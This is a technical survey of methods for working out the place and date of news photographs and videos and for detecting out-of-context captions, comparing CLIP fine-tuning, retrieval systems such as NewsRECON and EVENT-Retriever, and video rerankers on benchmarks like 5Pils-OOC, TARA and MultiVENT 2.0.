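For a realistic test, Tonglet and colleagues assembled 5Pils-OOC from the work of three fact-checking organisations. It has 624 images, many from India and East Africa. Each image has the false caption that the fact-checkers debunked and an accurate one that GPT-4 wrote from their findings. The table compares COVE with RED-DOT, AITR and SNIFFER, a detector built on a multimodal language model. The figures are percentages, and the last two columns show results on 5Pils-OOC.

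| Method | NewsCLIPpings accuracy | 5Pils-OOC accuracy | True captions accepted | False captions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90.3 | 46.8 | 42.8 | 50.8 |
| AITR | 93.5 | 52.6 | 81.4 | 23.9 |
| SNIFFER | 88.4 | 56.3 | 86.4 | 26.1 |
| COVE | 86.7 | 58.2 | 33.0 | 83.3 |
| COVE, given the true context | 95.1 | 95.9 | 99.7 | 92.1 |

All the systems do far worse on the real cases, where guessing would score 50 per cent. COVE catches most of the false captions but also rejects two-thirds of the true ones, so an editor couldn't rely on its results.

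The last row shows that finding the context is the hard part, since Llama 3 can usually spot the contradiction once it has the right place and date. The 99.7 per cent means little because GPT-4 wrote the accurate captions from the same facts, but the 92.1 per cent is more informative because it covers captions from real misinformation.

On a scale from 0 to 100, COVE's predicted locations scored 28.9 on 5Pils-OOC and its dates only 7.0. The date score was low partly because Tonglet and colleagues, to keep the comparison fair, gave every system only the titles of the web pages and not their publication dates. CLIP also caused errors by matching pictures to irrelevant Wikipedia entries. These matches accounted for a third of COVE's errors in a sample from 5Pils-OOC but none in a sample from NewsCLIPpings, whose pictures are mostly from Western countries. Reverse image search found nothing for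 172 of the 624 images, and on these *NewsRECON* beat COVE by searching news articles instead.

A recovered context can still help people judge captions. Tonglet and colleagues gave students 30 NewsCLIPpings photographs with three new captions each. One group of three students judged 34 per cent of the captions correctly without help and 86 per cent after reading COVE's context. Another group's accuracy rose from 39 to 60 per cent with SNIFFER's explanations, which often cover only what was wrong with an earlier caption. The study was small and used only photographs for which the system had already detected the earlier false caption, so COVE's contexts were probably better than usual.

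### Posts from X and missing evidence

Newer work tests detectors on posts from social media. Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild*, collected 5,704 posts from X, labelled with the help of Community Notes, through which the site's users add corrections. They left out manipulated and AI-generated pictures. In one post, a photograph supposedly showed an American congresswoman at an Al Qaeda camp. Web articles showed that the picture dated from 1978, four years before she was born. This contradiction could hardly be detected from the similarity score.

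Their detector, TRENT, uses CLIP to embed the picture, the post and excerpts from web articles, then compares each of the three with the other two. The paper reports that TRENT consistently beat specialised detectors and commercial models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. About half the articles in the collection were published after the post they were used to check, so the researchers also ran tests with earlier articles only, which is closer to checking a new claim.

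Ni's system, SAFE-MR, also uses CLIP embeddings, but it estimates separately whether a caption is false and whether there is enough evidence to decide. For the Mabi photograph, a news report of a flood in City A should lead it to abstain, because the report doesn't mention this picture. A record from the Japanese mapping agency that took the photograph should lead it to reject the caption. In a test on 600 posts with varying evidence, SAFE-MR answered the four-fifths of cases it ranked as safest and got 8.5 per cent of them wrong. Choosing cases by an ordinary confidence score gave an error rate of 13.8 per cent.

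SAFE-MR classified 77.4 per cent of all 1,000 VERITE cases correctly. Ni also reran the older detectors AITR and MUSE, which scored 70.3 and 67.5 per cent. Always answering "false" would score 66.2 per cent, because about two-thirds of the cases are misleading.

When Ni removed all outside evidence from the 600 posts, SAFE-MR's accuracy fell from 84.6 to 64.3 per cent and AITR's from 77.4 to 60.4.

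## Does fine-tuning on news teach CLIP to tell events apart?

Fine-tuning on news photographs makes CLIP better at recognising places but hardly better at finding a particular event. The clearest evidence comes from *NewsRECON*, which describes a system that estimates where and when a photograph was taken by finding related news articles. Fine-tuning raised the share of photographs whose top-ranked article was about the right place from 14.6 to 18.6 per cent. The share whose top-ranked article also had roughly the right date rose from 1.4 to 1.7 per cent.

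### TARA and CLIP+

*There's a Time and Place for Reasoning Beyond the Image* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced TARA, the dataset behind these figures. It contains about 15,000 photographs that the *New York Times* published between January 2010 and May 2021. A model has to give the place and date from the picture alone. The correct answers come mainly from the captions.

Crowd workers judged whether someone could work out the place and time of each test image without searching online. Fu and colleagues shortened the date to the year if most workers thought only the year could be guessed, and removed the answer if most thought it was impossible to guess. In one example, demonstrators use a placard in Punjabi to ask India's prime minister why he sent "our vaccine" abroad. The language suggests Punjab, and someone who followed the dispute could date the image to May 2021.

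CLIP+ is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 12,306 TARA photographs, each paired with a sentence stating its place and date. It predicted the right place for 15.7 per cent of the 1,571 test pictures, up from 11.1 per cent for plain CLIP, and the right date for 1.0 per cent, up from 0.5 per cent. The number of correct dates therefore rose from about seven to at most 16.

*QR-CLIP* (2023) attributes the low date score to a lack of time information in the images. This can't be the whole explanation, because the crowd workers had already rejected pictures they thought nobody could date. Many of the clues in the remaining pictures help only someone who knows the news. The QR-CLIP model, which adds outside knowledge to the picture, raised date accuracy by about 2.5 points over fine-tuned CLIP.

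Fu and colleagues also chose 30 photographs of famous events from after January 2021. An expert who could search the web for clues seen in a picture, but not for the picture itself, identified 86 per cent of the places and 76 per cent of the dates. CLIP and CLIP+ each identified 13 per cent of the places and none of the dates.

In another test, the models had to choose the summary of the article published with each photograph. Plain CLIP was right 28.2 per cent of the time and CLIP+ 26.5 per cent. Training on places and dates alone didn't help CLIP match pictures to descriptions of events.

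### Why a short list of dates flatters a model

Fu and colleagues let the models choose only among places and dates that occur in the test set. This makes dating a picture much easier. If the list contains only one date in early March 2015, a model that can place a picture within that fortnight will also get the exact day right.

In *NewsRECON*, the system's top-ranked article gave the exact date for 3.2 per cent of the test pictures. Moving each predicted date to the nearest one in the test set raised this to 12.4 per cent without any further training. Accuracy on places rose only from 30.0 to 31.5 per cent.

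With the same short list, CLIP+ scored 8.1 per cent on dates and 19.4 on places. These figures are higher than those Fu and colleagues reported, presumably in part because *NewsRECON* accepts a full date when the correct answer gives only its year. An archive has no such list, so 8.1 per cent overstates how well CLIP+ would date its photographs.

### How NewsRECON learns from articles

The system searches a collection of about 89,000 articles from the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba, first discarded articles, such as one about budget deficits, that were unlikely to have a picture of an event. It then wrote up to five captions for each remaining article, describing pictures that might go with it. CLIP compares the photograph with these captions. The researchers removed every *New York Times* article that contained a test photograph, so the system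 can't succeed by finding the article the photograph came from.

In this system, an event is a place and a range of dates. An article counts as relevant if it lists the photograph's location and appeared within seven days before or after the photograph's date. One sentence in the appendix gives three days, but the published settings use seven. A climate march and a football match in Glasgow in the same week would count as one event.

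The researchers checked 30 training photographs that had only one relevant article each. The place and date were right for 27, but only 11 of the articles described the exact event in the picture. Much of the training therefore teaches CLIP to match photographs with articles about other events in the same city that fortnight.

Each training batch has 256 pairs. Half match a TARA photograph with a caption for a relevant article. The rest come from articles unrelated to any training photograph, each paired with its own picture, so that training also covers events outside TARA.

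The program builds each batch one pair at a time and keeps a list of forbidden captions, so that no caption in the batch is relevant to more than one photograph. Otherwise, one Glasgow photograph's caption could be counted as wrong for another. This method removes false negatives but doesn't add hard negatives, so a caption about the London march will be in the same batch as a Glasgow photograph only by chance.

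### What each stage adds

After this first search, the system reranks the articles with cross-encoders, models that score a query and a candidate together. The location cross-encoder compares the photograph with a sentence such as "An image from Glasgow". For events, the system groups the top 50 articles into clusters that share a place and span at most 15 days. The event cross-encoder then compares the photograph with each cluster's place and dates.

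The table shows results on TARA's development set, which has 1,552 photographs. R@K appears to be the share of photographs with at least one relevant article in the top K.

| Version | Event R@1 | Event R@5 | Location R@1 | Location R@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 1.4 | 4.0 | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 1.7 | 4.6 | 18.6 | 36.0 |
| With location cross-encoder | 1.5 | 4.9 | 28.6 | 42.9 |
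| With event cross-encoder, no clusters | 1.7 | 4.6 | 16.6 | 32.3 |
| With event cross-encoder and clusters | 2.1 | 5.4 | 20.2 | 32.7 |

Any article relevant to the event is also relevant to the place, so dividing event R@1 by location R@1 shows how often a top article about the right place also has the right date. The result is about 10 per cent (1.4/14.6) before fine-tuning and 9 per cent (1.7/18.6) afterwards. If articles about a city were spread evenly over 12 years, one chosen at random would fall in the right 15 days 0.3 per cent of the time. CLIP therefore gets some information about the date from the picture, perhaps because a flood or an election narrows down the possible dates. But fine-tuning didn't add to that information, and better recognition of places is enough to explain the small rise in event R@1.

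The rise is also only about four photographs, from roughly 22 to 26. Even the best version ranks a relevant article first for only about 33 of the 1,552 photographs.

Relevant articles appear much more often further down the list. Fine-tuning raised event R@100 from 37.1 to 43.7 per cent, so nearly half the photographs have a relevant article somewhere in the top 100. Recognising the city would account for much of this. Suppose a model knows only the city and returns 100 articles about it, spread evenly over 12 years. The chance that at least one falls in the right 15 days is

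$$1-\left(1-\frac{15}{4383}\right)^{100}\approx 0.29$$

The researchers also read the top three articles for 30 dated test photographs. For seven of the photographs, at least one article matched the event. This rate is far higher than the 5.4 per cent in the table, perhaps because a reader would accept a relevant article published a month later. Thirty photographs are too few for a precise figure.

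The location cross-encoder brings the largest gain, but some of it may come from learning which places the newspaper covers most. According to the published settings, it joins the picture's embedding $x$ to the place sentence's embedding $y$ and passes the result through a single linear layer:

$$\text{score}=w_1\cdot x+w_2\cdot y+b$$

For any one photograph, the first term is the same for every article, so the layer, if it works as described, can only score some place names higher than others, whatever the picture shows. The picture still affects the final ranking, because the system multiplies this score by the similarity score from fine-tuned CLIP. A general bias toward certain places would explain why event R@1 fell slightly while location R@1 rose by ten points. The event cross-encoder also uses the products and differences of the two embeddings' entries, so it can compare the picture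 with the text directly.

### Giving the articles to a language model

The retrieved articles are more useful as evidence for a multimodal language model than as final answers. *NewsRECON* asked five small open-weight models for the place and date of each test photograph, first without help and then with the system's top three articles. It scored the answers with GREAT, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for nearby places and dates.

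All five models scored higher with the articles, by 9.7 points on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5VL was the best both with and without them, and its score rose from 54.9 to 59.4. With the articles, it named the exact place for 35.5 per cent of the photographs, up from 32.5, and the exact date for 4.8 per cent, up from 3.2.

The articles can also make a correct answer wrong. In a sample of 50 photographs, Qwen2.5VL used them to correct the location of five but changed six correct locations to wrong ones. In three of these six cases, the model had first recognised a famous person or read the writing on a building, then chose a different place based on the articles. In another, the system retrieved articles about China because the photograph showed an East Asian doctor, although the other people in it appeared to be from the Caribbean and the picture was probably from the earthquake in Haiti. In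 the last two, the articles were relevant but the model did not use them.

Dates were harder, as the top three articles contained the right date for only three of the 50 photographs. Qwen2.5VL used it in two of those cases. A high retrieval score was generally a good sign that the place was right, but not the date.

The system's GREAT score on the development set fell only from 55.6 to 54.4 when the researchers removed two-thirds of its articles. If the system relied on finding reports of the exact event, the score should have fallen further. It probably gets much of its credit from articles about the same place and roughly the same period.

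New articles can extend the system to later years without retraining. It scored 41.4 on 75 pictures from 2022 and 2023 in 5Pils-OOC, the fact-checkers' collection, compared with 38.7 on the whole set.

### Earlier training on news

Researchers had already tried several other ways of training CLIP on news. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) collected 106,875 captioned pictures from the broadcaster Voice of America for *CLIP-Event*. Software identified the main event in each caption and the role of each participant, then generated false captions by changing the type of event or swapping the roles. For a picture of protesters carrying an injured man on a stretcher, one false caption describes them as arresting him.

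Plain CLIP ranked the right picture first in 21.2 per cent of caption searches on the Voice of America test set. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news captions raised this to 23.5 per cent, and the full method raised it to 27.5. The full method also matches the participants named in the caption with objects in the picture, which accounts for two percentage points of the gain. R@1 on COCO rose too, from 30.3 to 34.0 per cent, so general ability didn't decline.

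But an "event" in this work is closer to a type of scene. The true and false captions about the stretcher all place the scene on Independence Square, so CLIP can't learn from the false ones where it happened. A model could score higher on this test by getting better at telling a rescue from an arrest.

In *NewsStories*, Tan, Plummer and colleagues (2022) grouped articles from different news organisations into stories and fine-tuned CLIP's final layers to match an article with a set of pictures. The table gives R@1, in per cent, for finding the right set. Each set has five pictures in NewsStories and three in GoodNews, which is drawn from the *New York Times*. None of the models had trained on GoodNews.

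| Training | NewsStories | GoodNews |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 31.0 | 22.3 |
| One picture at a time | 35.9 | 17.3 |
| Average of the set | 49.1 | 28.7 |
| Average, plus the best sentence for each picture | 54.2 | 29.4 |

Fine-tuning on single pictures improved CLIP's results on NewsStories but worsened them on GoodNews, even though both datasets contain news. A photograph often illustrates only part of a story, so training CLIP to match each one to the whole article may teach it misleading connections. Fine-tuning on sets of pictures improved results on both datasets.

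Sets can also contain more evidence of the event. If each photograph of a march independently has a 20 per cent chance of showing a useful clue, five photographs have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one clue. An archive can use sets only if it already knows which pictures belong together, for instance because they came from the same assignment. Even the set-based models mix up events. For one story about a fire, a model also returned pictures from other stories involving fire.

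Theisen trained C-CLIP on comments instead of descriptions. The model combines CLIP's image encoder with a multilingual text encoder, and its largest version was trained on two million Russian Telegram posts about the war in Ukraine. In a search of 1,000 Telegram posts, this version ranked the correct match in the top ten for 67.3 per cent of queries (R@10), compared with 30.8 per cent for the best model without this training.

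The improvement didn't carry over to other material. On tweets about protests in Brazil, the same model's R@10 was 7.6 per cent, compared with 24.6 for a model with no social-media training. On COCO, its R@1 was 4.4 per cent, while the comparison models scored between 57 and 66. Theisen joined the two encoders with new layers that had never been trained on ordinary descriptions, so the low scores aren't simply the result of CLIP forgetting.

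One Telegram query concerned the removal of Soviet monuments in Narva, Estonia. C-CLIP's top five results were four pictures of monuments and one of a Soviet flag. One monument picture came from the Narva post, and the other three came from posts about Odesa, Horlivka and the Dnipropetrovsk region. Theisen reasonably counts those three as useful to someone researching monuments, but they show the wrong events for someone who wants to see what happened in Narva.

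### Hard negatives from the same scene type

To train CLIP directly to tell marches apart, a batch would need photographs and captions from several marches. Each photograph's hard negatives, the wrong captions that closely resemble the right one, would then include captions from other marches. Results on visible details suggest that hard negatives can help a great deal. *β-CLIP* (2025) reports a test of matching part of a picture with one of 11 similar descriptions. CLIP chose correctly 12.0 per cent of the time, only slightly better than guessing. FG-CLIP, trained with ten million hard negatives and descriptions of individual image regions, reached 46.1 per cent.

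Without hard negatives, fine-tuning can soon run out of useful examples. In *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on long captions in batches of 128. During the first pass through the data, the loss was already below 0.001 on 80 per cent of the batches they measured. The model could easily reject most of the wrong captions, but it still confused the right caption with the few that closely resembled it.

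Their method, HN-CLIP, makes similar captions harder to beat during training. It adds half the similarity between the two captions' embeddings, $t_i$ and $t_j$, to the score of each wrong caption:

$$s'_{ij}=s_{ij}+0.5\,(t_i\cdot t_j),\qquad j\neq i$$

A wrong caption with a text similarity of 0.93 gets an extra 0.465, while one with a similarity of 0.50 gets 0.25, so the model must separate the closest captions by a wider margin. Combined with a second loss that matches words with parts of the picture, this raised R@1 by 2.5 to 4.0 points over the best competing method on each of four benchmarks.

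A news archive could apply the same formula to captions about different marches. It would also need a list of forbidden captions like *NewsRECON*'s, because two captions for the Glasgow march would be even more alike.

Another option is to alter captions, as Yoon and colleagues did with names and Kargi and colleagues did with short phrases for CS-CLIP. But a program that replaces "Glasgow" with "London" in a true caption might leave "Scottish police" unchanged, and the text encoder could then learn to give such inconsistent captions low scores without using the picture. Real captions from other marches avoid this problem because each one is correct for some picture in the batch.

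Hard negatives can't teach CLIP to see facts that aren't in the picture. Suppose 30 per cent of march photographs contain a clue that separates the true caption from a false one, and the captions are otherwise equally likely. A model that has learned every clue gets those photographs right and has to guess on the rest. Its accuracy on new photographs is

$$0.30+0.70\times 0.5=0.65$$

More training can't raise this. However, the model can lower its loss on the training photographs by memorising which caption belongs to each blurred crowd. This is a risk because CLIP has hundreds of millions of adjustable weights and only 12,306 photographs for fine-tuning. Memorising could help a search of those same photographs, but an archive that has their captions can search the text instead.

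### What fine-tuning can cost

Fine-tuning CLIP on a narrow set of pictures can make it worse at tasks it could already do. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, trained a small CLIP model separately on four classification tasks. The table shows how much of its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a general test with 100 categories, remained after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the image encoder's weights, while low-rank updates add small trained corrections to some of them.

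| Training pictures | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank updates |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 41% | 86% |
| Pet breeds | 22% | 98% |
| Textures | 21% | 85% |
| Traffic signs | 7% | 67% |

Plain CLIP scored 61.3 per cent on CIFAR-100, but after training on traffic signs it scored about 4 per cent. Low-rank updates caused much less forgetting, but the model sometimes learned the new task less well. On traffic signs, it reached 81 per cent accuracy with low-rank updates and 95 per cent with full fine-tuning.

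Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones recovered much of the lost accuracy. For the model fine-tuned on satellite images, an equal mix kept 91 per cent of CIFAR-100 accuracy, compared with 44 per cent for the fine-tuned weights alone, and still classified 94.5 per cent of the satellite images correctly.

Xia's tasks are much narrower than news, and fine-tuning for retrieval seems to do less damage. *ERCLIP* (2026) reports that training on long captions improved retrieval on COCO but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.2 to 6.1 points in most versions. Adding a loss to preserve the original abilities recovered 1.5 to 2.1 points. *CLIP-FMoE* (2026) found an average drop of nearly 4 per cent across classification tests after ordinary fine-tuning. Its design, which combines several specialised parts within the network, kept the drop below 1 per cent.

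Even a modest loss matters for event search, because CLIP must recognise a march before it can use clues to which march it is. To spot the problem early, Xia compared each fine-tuned version's internal features with those of the original CLIP on a few hundred unlabelled pictures after one pass through the training data. The versions whose features had changed most nearly always went on to forget the most. An archive could run the same comparison on its own photographs before re-embedding the whole collection.

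## What do more accurate event-search systems add to CLIP?

More accurate systems find the event by searching text, then use an image-text model to choose among the few pictures the search returns. The text may be a news article, a transcript, writing on the screen or a title. Dates and coordinates in the picture file can also identify the event. For pictures and videos with none of these, newer systems do little better than CLIP.

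### From a caption to an article to a picture

EVENTA 2025 was a competition on OpenEvents V1, the news collection in which CLIP ranked the right image first for 16 per cent of captions. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Event-Enriched Image Analysis Grand Challenge at ACM Multimedia 2025* that 45 teams registered. The rules barred commercial models, so the results don't show what the strongest models of the time could have done.

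*EVENT-Retriever* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won the caption-to-image track. The system searches the articles first, so it never compares the caption with all 415,324 images. It joins each article's title, date and text into one document and embeds it in advance with Qwen3-Embedding, a text model from Alibaba. It then embeds the caption with the same model and retrieves the nearest articles. For a caption describing the climate march through Glasgow in November 2021, these should include reports on that march, the summit and other climate marches.

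A language model, Qwen3-Reranker, then processes the caption together with each of these articles. It is prompted to judge whether the article gives relevant details for identifying the picture, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes the article's score. Since the input includes the publication date, the model can give a lower score to a report from 2019 that otherwise fits well.

Next, the system goes down the list of articles until it has at least ten images from at least three articles. GME, an image-text model built on Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, scores each image against the caption. The system keeps up to three images per article and lists those from the top article first. If the top article is wrong, the first result is therefore usually wrong too, even if an image from another article matches the caption well.

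Finally, the system merges the lists from several versions of itself by reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only an image's rank $r$ in each list:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{\text{lists}}\frac{1}{60+r}$$

An image that comes second in two lists scores $2/62 \approx 0.0323$. One that comes first in one list and fifth in the other scores $1/61+1/65 \approx 0.0318$, so the more consistent image ranks higher.

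Vo and colleagues tested the article search on 1,000 captions from the training set. The table shows how often the right article came first or in the top ten.

| Article search | Reranker | R@1 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | none | 43% | 66% |
| BGE-M3 | BGE reranker | 36% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8B | none | 55% | 77% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8B | Qwen3-Reranker, 0.6B | 60% | 77% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8B | Qwen3-Reranker, 8B | 69% | 77% |

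A good reranker helps a lot, but the BGE reranker made the top result worse. Reranking didn't change R@10, which suggests it only reordered the ten articles already found. If the right article isn't among those ten, the later stages can't recover it.

CLIP usually picks the right image once a system has found the right article. When choosing only among that article's images, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP model was correct for 78 per cent of training captions, SigLIP for 76 per cent and GME for 85 per cent. Images in one article often show the same event, so the model mainly has to match the description of the scene. Finding the article removes almost all of the 415,324 candidates, while replacing CLIP with GME to choose among the rest raises accuracy by seven percentage points.

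A wrong picture from the right article often still shows the right event, so the 69 per cent score for articles may be a better guide than R@1 for images to how often the system finds the event. But the captions were written from these same articles, which raises both figures.

### Filtering by names

*Leveraging Lightweight Entity Extraction for Scalable Event-Based Image Retrieval* (Dao, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that relies on names to find the article. The program extracts people, organisations, places, dates and numbers from the caption, searches the articles once for these items and once for the whole caption, then combines the two lists of results. It gives the most weight to people's names, followed by organisations, numbers and places.

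The search software ranks articles with BM25, a long-established formula that adds up a contribution from each query word found in the article. In a common version, a word that appears in $n$ of $N$ articles has this weight:

$$\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$$

Among the 202,803 articles in OpenEvents V1, BM25 would give a weight of 1.4 to a word found in 50,000 articles and 7.6 to a surname found in 100. It thus gives the most weight to rare names, which CLIP is least likely to have learned, and it needs no pictures of the people or places named.

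Exact word matching misses words with similar meanings, such as "demonstration" and "march". Dao and colleagues add synonyms from WordNet to reduce this problem. Their name extractor also misses events that a caption describes without naming, such as "thousands walked out of school over the climate".

Two versions of BEiT-3, an image-text model from Microsoft, then rank the images from the selected articles. BEiT-3 accepts 512 tokens, compared with CLIP's 77, so it can process a whole caption. Dao and colleagues fine-tuned one version on OpenEvents V1 but left its image encoder unchanged. Each image's similarity score $s$ gets a bonus that depends on the rank $r$ of its article:

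$$s' = s+\gamma\,\sigma(\alpha s-\beta\ln r)$$

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the size of the bonus. With this formula, a very good match from the fifth article can rank above a poor one from the first, which the winning system's fixed order doesn't allow.

### Results on the public and private tests

EVENTA had a public test, which teams could use while developing their systems, and a private test for the final ranking. CLIP's score comes from the public test, so it is comparable only to the figures in the first column.

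| System | Public mAP | Private mAP | Private R@1 | Private R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 0.247 | – | – | – |
| Vo and colleagues, one version | 0.525 | 0.552 | 44.5% | 73.3% |
| Vo and colleagues, several versions fused | – | 0.563 | 46.9% | 74.4% |
| 23Trinitrotoluen (second) | 0.539 | 0.558 | 45.6% | 76.2% |
| LastSong (third) | – | 0.549 | 44.9% | 73.8% |
| Dao and colleagues (fourth) | 0.559 | 0.521 | 42.8% | 70.5% |

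The second-placed team split the articles into passages, then combined OpenCLIP and text embeddings with BM25. The third searched the articles both as short passages and as whole documents, then combined each article's similarity with that of its images. All three leading teams searched the articles first.

On the public test, Dao and colleagues more than doubled CLIP's mAP and raised R@1 from 15.9 to 45.4 per cent. They took CLIP's figures from the paper by Nguyen and colleagues that introduced the benchmark. The public test has 6,000 captions in that paper but 3,000 in Dao and colleagues' paper, so the comparison may not use exactly the same captions, though the improvement in scores is far too large for chance to explain.

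The ranking of the top systems is much less certain. Dao and colleagues led the public test but came fourth in the private one, where the winner beat the second team at R@1 by only 26 of 2,000 captions.

### An altered copy in the image-to-article track

In the competition's other track, teams received a picture and had to find the article it came from. The EVENTA site lists the winner, Cerebro, with an R@1 of 98.9 per cent. The systems were almost certainly recognising each picture as an altered copy of one already in the collection, so this score does not show near-perfect recognition of events.

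The clearest evidence comes from *ReCap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), by the team in second place. Its system takes a heavily transformed picture, finds the corresponding image in the database and returns that image's article. It uses DINOv2, which was trained on images without any text and so never learned the names of places or events. DINOv2 alone still ranked the right article first 92.1 per cent of the time on the private test, and comparing small patches of the two pictures raised this to 97.7 per cent.

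*Beyond Vision* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes the third-placed system, which checked candidates with ORB and SIFT. These older methods find distinctive points, such as the corner of a window, and test whether they line up in both pictures. They work well on a cropped or distorted copy, but would usually fail to match two photographs of different parts of the same march. The system ranked the right article first 99.0 per cent of the time on the public test and 94.5 per cent on the private one, for which the organisers had altered the pictures heavily.

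The fourth-placed system (ductai05, 2025) also finds the most similar image and returns its source article. It reached 95.5 per cent by combining CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 without fine-tuning.

An archive can use this method to trace a photograph it has already published. To test event recognition, the organisers would have to remove the original and its near copies, then use a different photograph of the same event to search for the article.

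### Speech and writing in videos

Videos often contain words that help identify an event, such as a reporter saying "Glasgow" or a caption giving the date. *MMMORRF* (Samuel, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) tests how much images, speech and on-screen text each contribute to retrieval on MultiVENT 2.0, the benchmark of named events in online videos. Its system uses SigLIP to compare the query with 16 frames from each video, and separately searches a speech transcript and any text it can read in the frames.

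*MAGMaR Shared Task System Description* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned OmniEmbed on the benchmark's training videos. OmniEmbed can turn frames, sound and written text into a single embedding, so it can use speech without a transcript. The table gives NDCG@10 on the full test collection of about 109,800 videos.

| Model or system | What it searches | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | frames | 0.304 |
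| SigLIP | frames | 0.375 |
| MMMORRF | on-screen text | 0.415 |
| MMMORRF | speech | 0.427 |
| MMMORRF | speech and on-screen text | 0.551 |
| MMMORRF | speech, on-screen text and frames | 0.586 |
| OmniEmbed, fine-tuned | frames and sound | 0.709 |
| OmniEmbed, fine-tuned | titles, descriptions and transcripts | 0.710 |
| OmniEmbed, fine-tuned | all of these | 0.753 |

Searching speech and on-screen text together scores far higher than searching either alone. The search method also matters. Kriz and colleagues originally used CLIP's text encoder to compare the query with the transcripts, which scored only 0.267. Samuel and colleagues used a text-search model that keeps a separate vector for each token, and added machine translations of the transcripts.

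Adding the frames with equal weight raised the score from 0.551 to only 0.562, a difference that could be chance. Samuel and colleagues then gave each video its own weight $\alpha$, with $r_{\text{text}}$ and $r_{\text{frames}}$ as its ranks in the two searches:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\alpha}{r_{\text{text}}}+\frac{1-\alpha}{r_{\text{frames}}}$$

The value of $\alpha$ depends on how closely each video resembles a news broadcast, as measured by SigLIP. Text gets more weight in broadcasts, and frames get more in phone recordings. Suppose a phone clip ranks 50th on text and second on frames. With equal weights it scores 0.26, but with $\alpha = 0.2$ it scores about 0.40. SigLIP is well suited to this task because it only has to recognise a type of scene, and this weighting raised the result to 0.586.

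Extracting the text is slow. Samuel and colleagues needed about 37 seconds per video for transcription and on-screen text, compared with one second for the frames. Processing 109,800 videos one after another would take 47 days for the text and about 30 hours for the frames. The search takes about 0.3 seconds per query.

OmniEmbed's 0.753 is the highest of these scores, but it also uses titles and descriptions, which may contain the event's name. Its result from frames and sound alone is more comparable with MMMORRF's, although OmniEmbed had the advantage of being trained on the benchmark.

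The improvement almost disappears for unedited footage. Fine-tuned OmniEmbed scored 0.205 on these videos using frames and sound, while multilingual CLIP scored 0.198 using frames in the original tests, though the scores are comparable only if both papers calculated them in the same way. Using titles, descriptions and transcripts gave a score of 0.389, which rose only to 0.391 when frames and sound were added. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the pictures and sound in these videos are too noisy to provide much information.

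### Capture dates and coordinates

Cameras and phones usually record the time in a photograph's file, and phones often add coordinates. An archive can filter by these before ranking the images. For the Glasgow march, it could keep only pictures taken on 6 November 2021 within a few kilometres of the city centre. CLIP then only has to separate the march from other things photographed there that day, such as the summit or a wedding.

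Filtering by date or location alone is not enough, because campaigners marched in many other cities on the same day and many other marches have passed through Glasgow. Together, the two filters can supply identifying information that the picture lacks. In the earlier example with 500 equally common protests, a date and location that match only one would identify a blurred crowd scene as surely as a legible banner would.

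In DISBench, a Gemini model did clearly worse on single-event queries without its tool for reading dates and locations.

This information is often missing or wrong. Many social networks remove it from uploaded pictures, camera clocks can be wrong, and anyone can edit the fields. A scanned print may carry only the date of the scan. An archive with the photographer's original files can therefore gain much more from such filters than a fact-checker with a picture from social media.

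### Rerankers that process the query and video together

A cross-encoder, unlike CLIP, can weigh the details of a picture according to the query. If the query mentions Glasgow, the model can give weight to a small road sign that barely affects CLIP's embedding of the picture. It can also check whether two named politicians both appear, or whether a detail in the query contradicts the scene.

Skow, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *RANKVIDEO*, built such a reranker from Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model with 8 billion parameters. It takes the query and up to 32 frames, and compares the model's raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no":

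$$s=\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}}$$

A difference of 2 means the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.88 when "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. The model doesn't have to write out any reasoning.

The researchers first trained the model to write captions for 9,267 videos. They then trained it on groups of one relevant video and two irrelevant ones that an ordinary search had ranked high. These hard negatives matter because most of the videos a reranker scores already look plausible.

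Reranking CLIP's results with RANKVIDEO raised NDCG@10 on MultiVENT 2.0 from 0.306 to 0.478. Reranking MMMORRF's results raised the score from 0.585 to about 0.64. Zhan and colleagues reported a higher score of 0.753 in 2025 using titles and descriptions, but a reranker can work on top of any search, including theirs.

RANKVIDEO reorders only the top 100 videos from CLIP's search, which contain 60 per cent of the relevant ones. MMMORRF's top 100 contain 83 per cent, so using it for the first search would give a reranker such as RANKVIDEO more relevant videos to rank.

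Processing the query and video together requires suitable training to improve results. One version of OmniEmbed scored 0.495. Reranking its results with the ordinary Qwen3-VL lowered the score to 0.478, because the model answered "yes" far too often. Alibaba's own reranker lowered it to 0.465, and about three-quarters of the variation in that reranker's scores depended only on the video. RANKVIDEO raised the score to 0.566, with caption training alone bringing it to 0.559.

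The queries whose results changed most show where the method works. The first relevant video for Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate hearing rose from 92nd to first, and the one for SpaceX's sixth operational mission rose from 93rd to second. But the first relevant video for Typhoon Lekima fell from second to fifth, and the one for Typhoon Maysak fell from second to sixth. Skow and colleagues suggest that footage of different storms often looks similar, with scenes such as rushing water. These are extreme cases, so they don't show how often the model gets a named event right.

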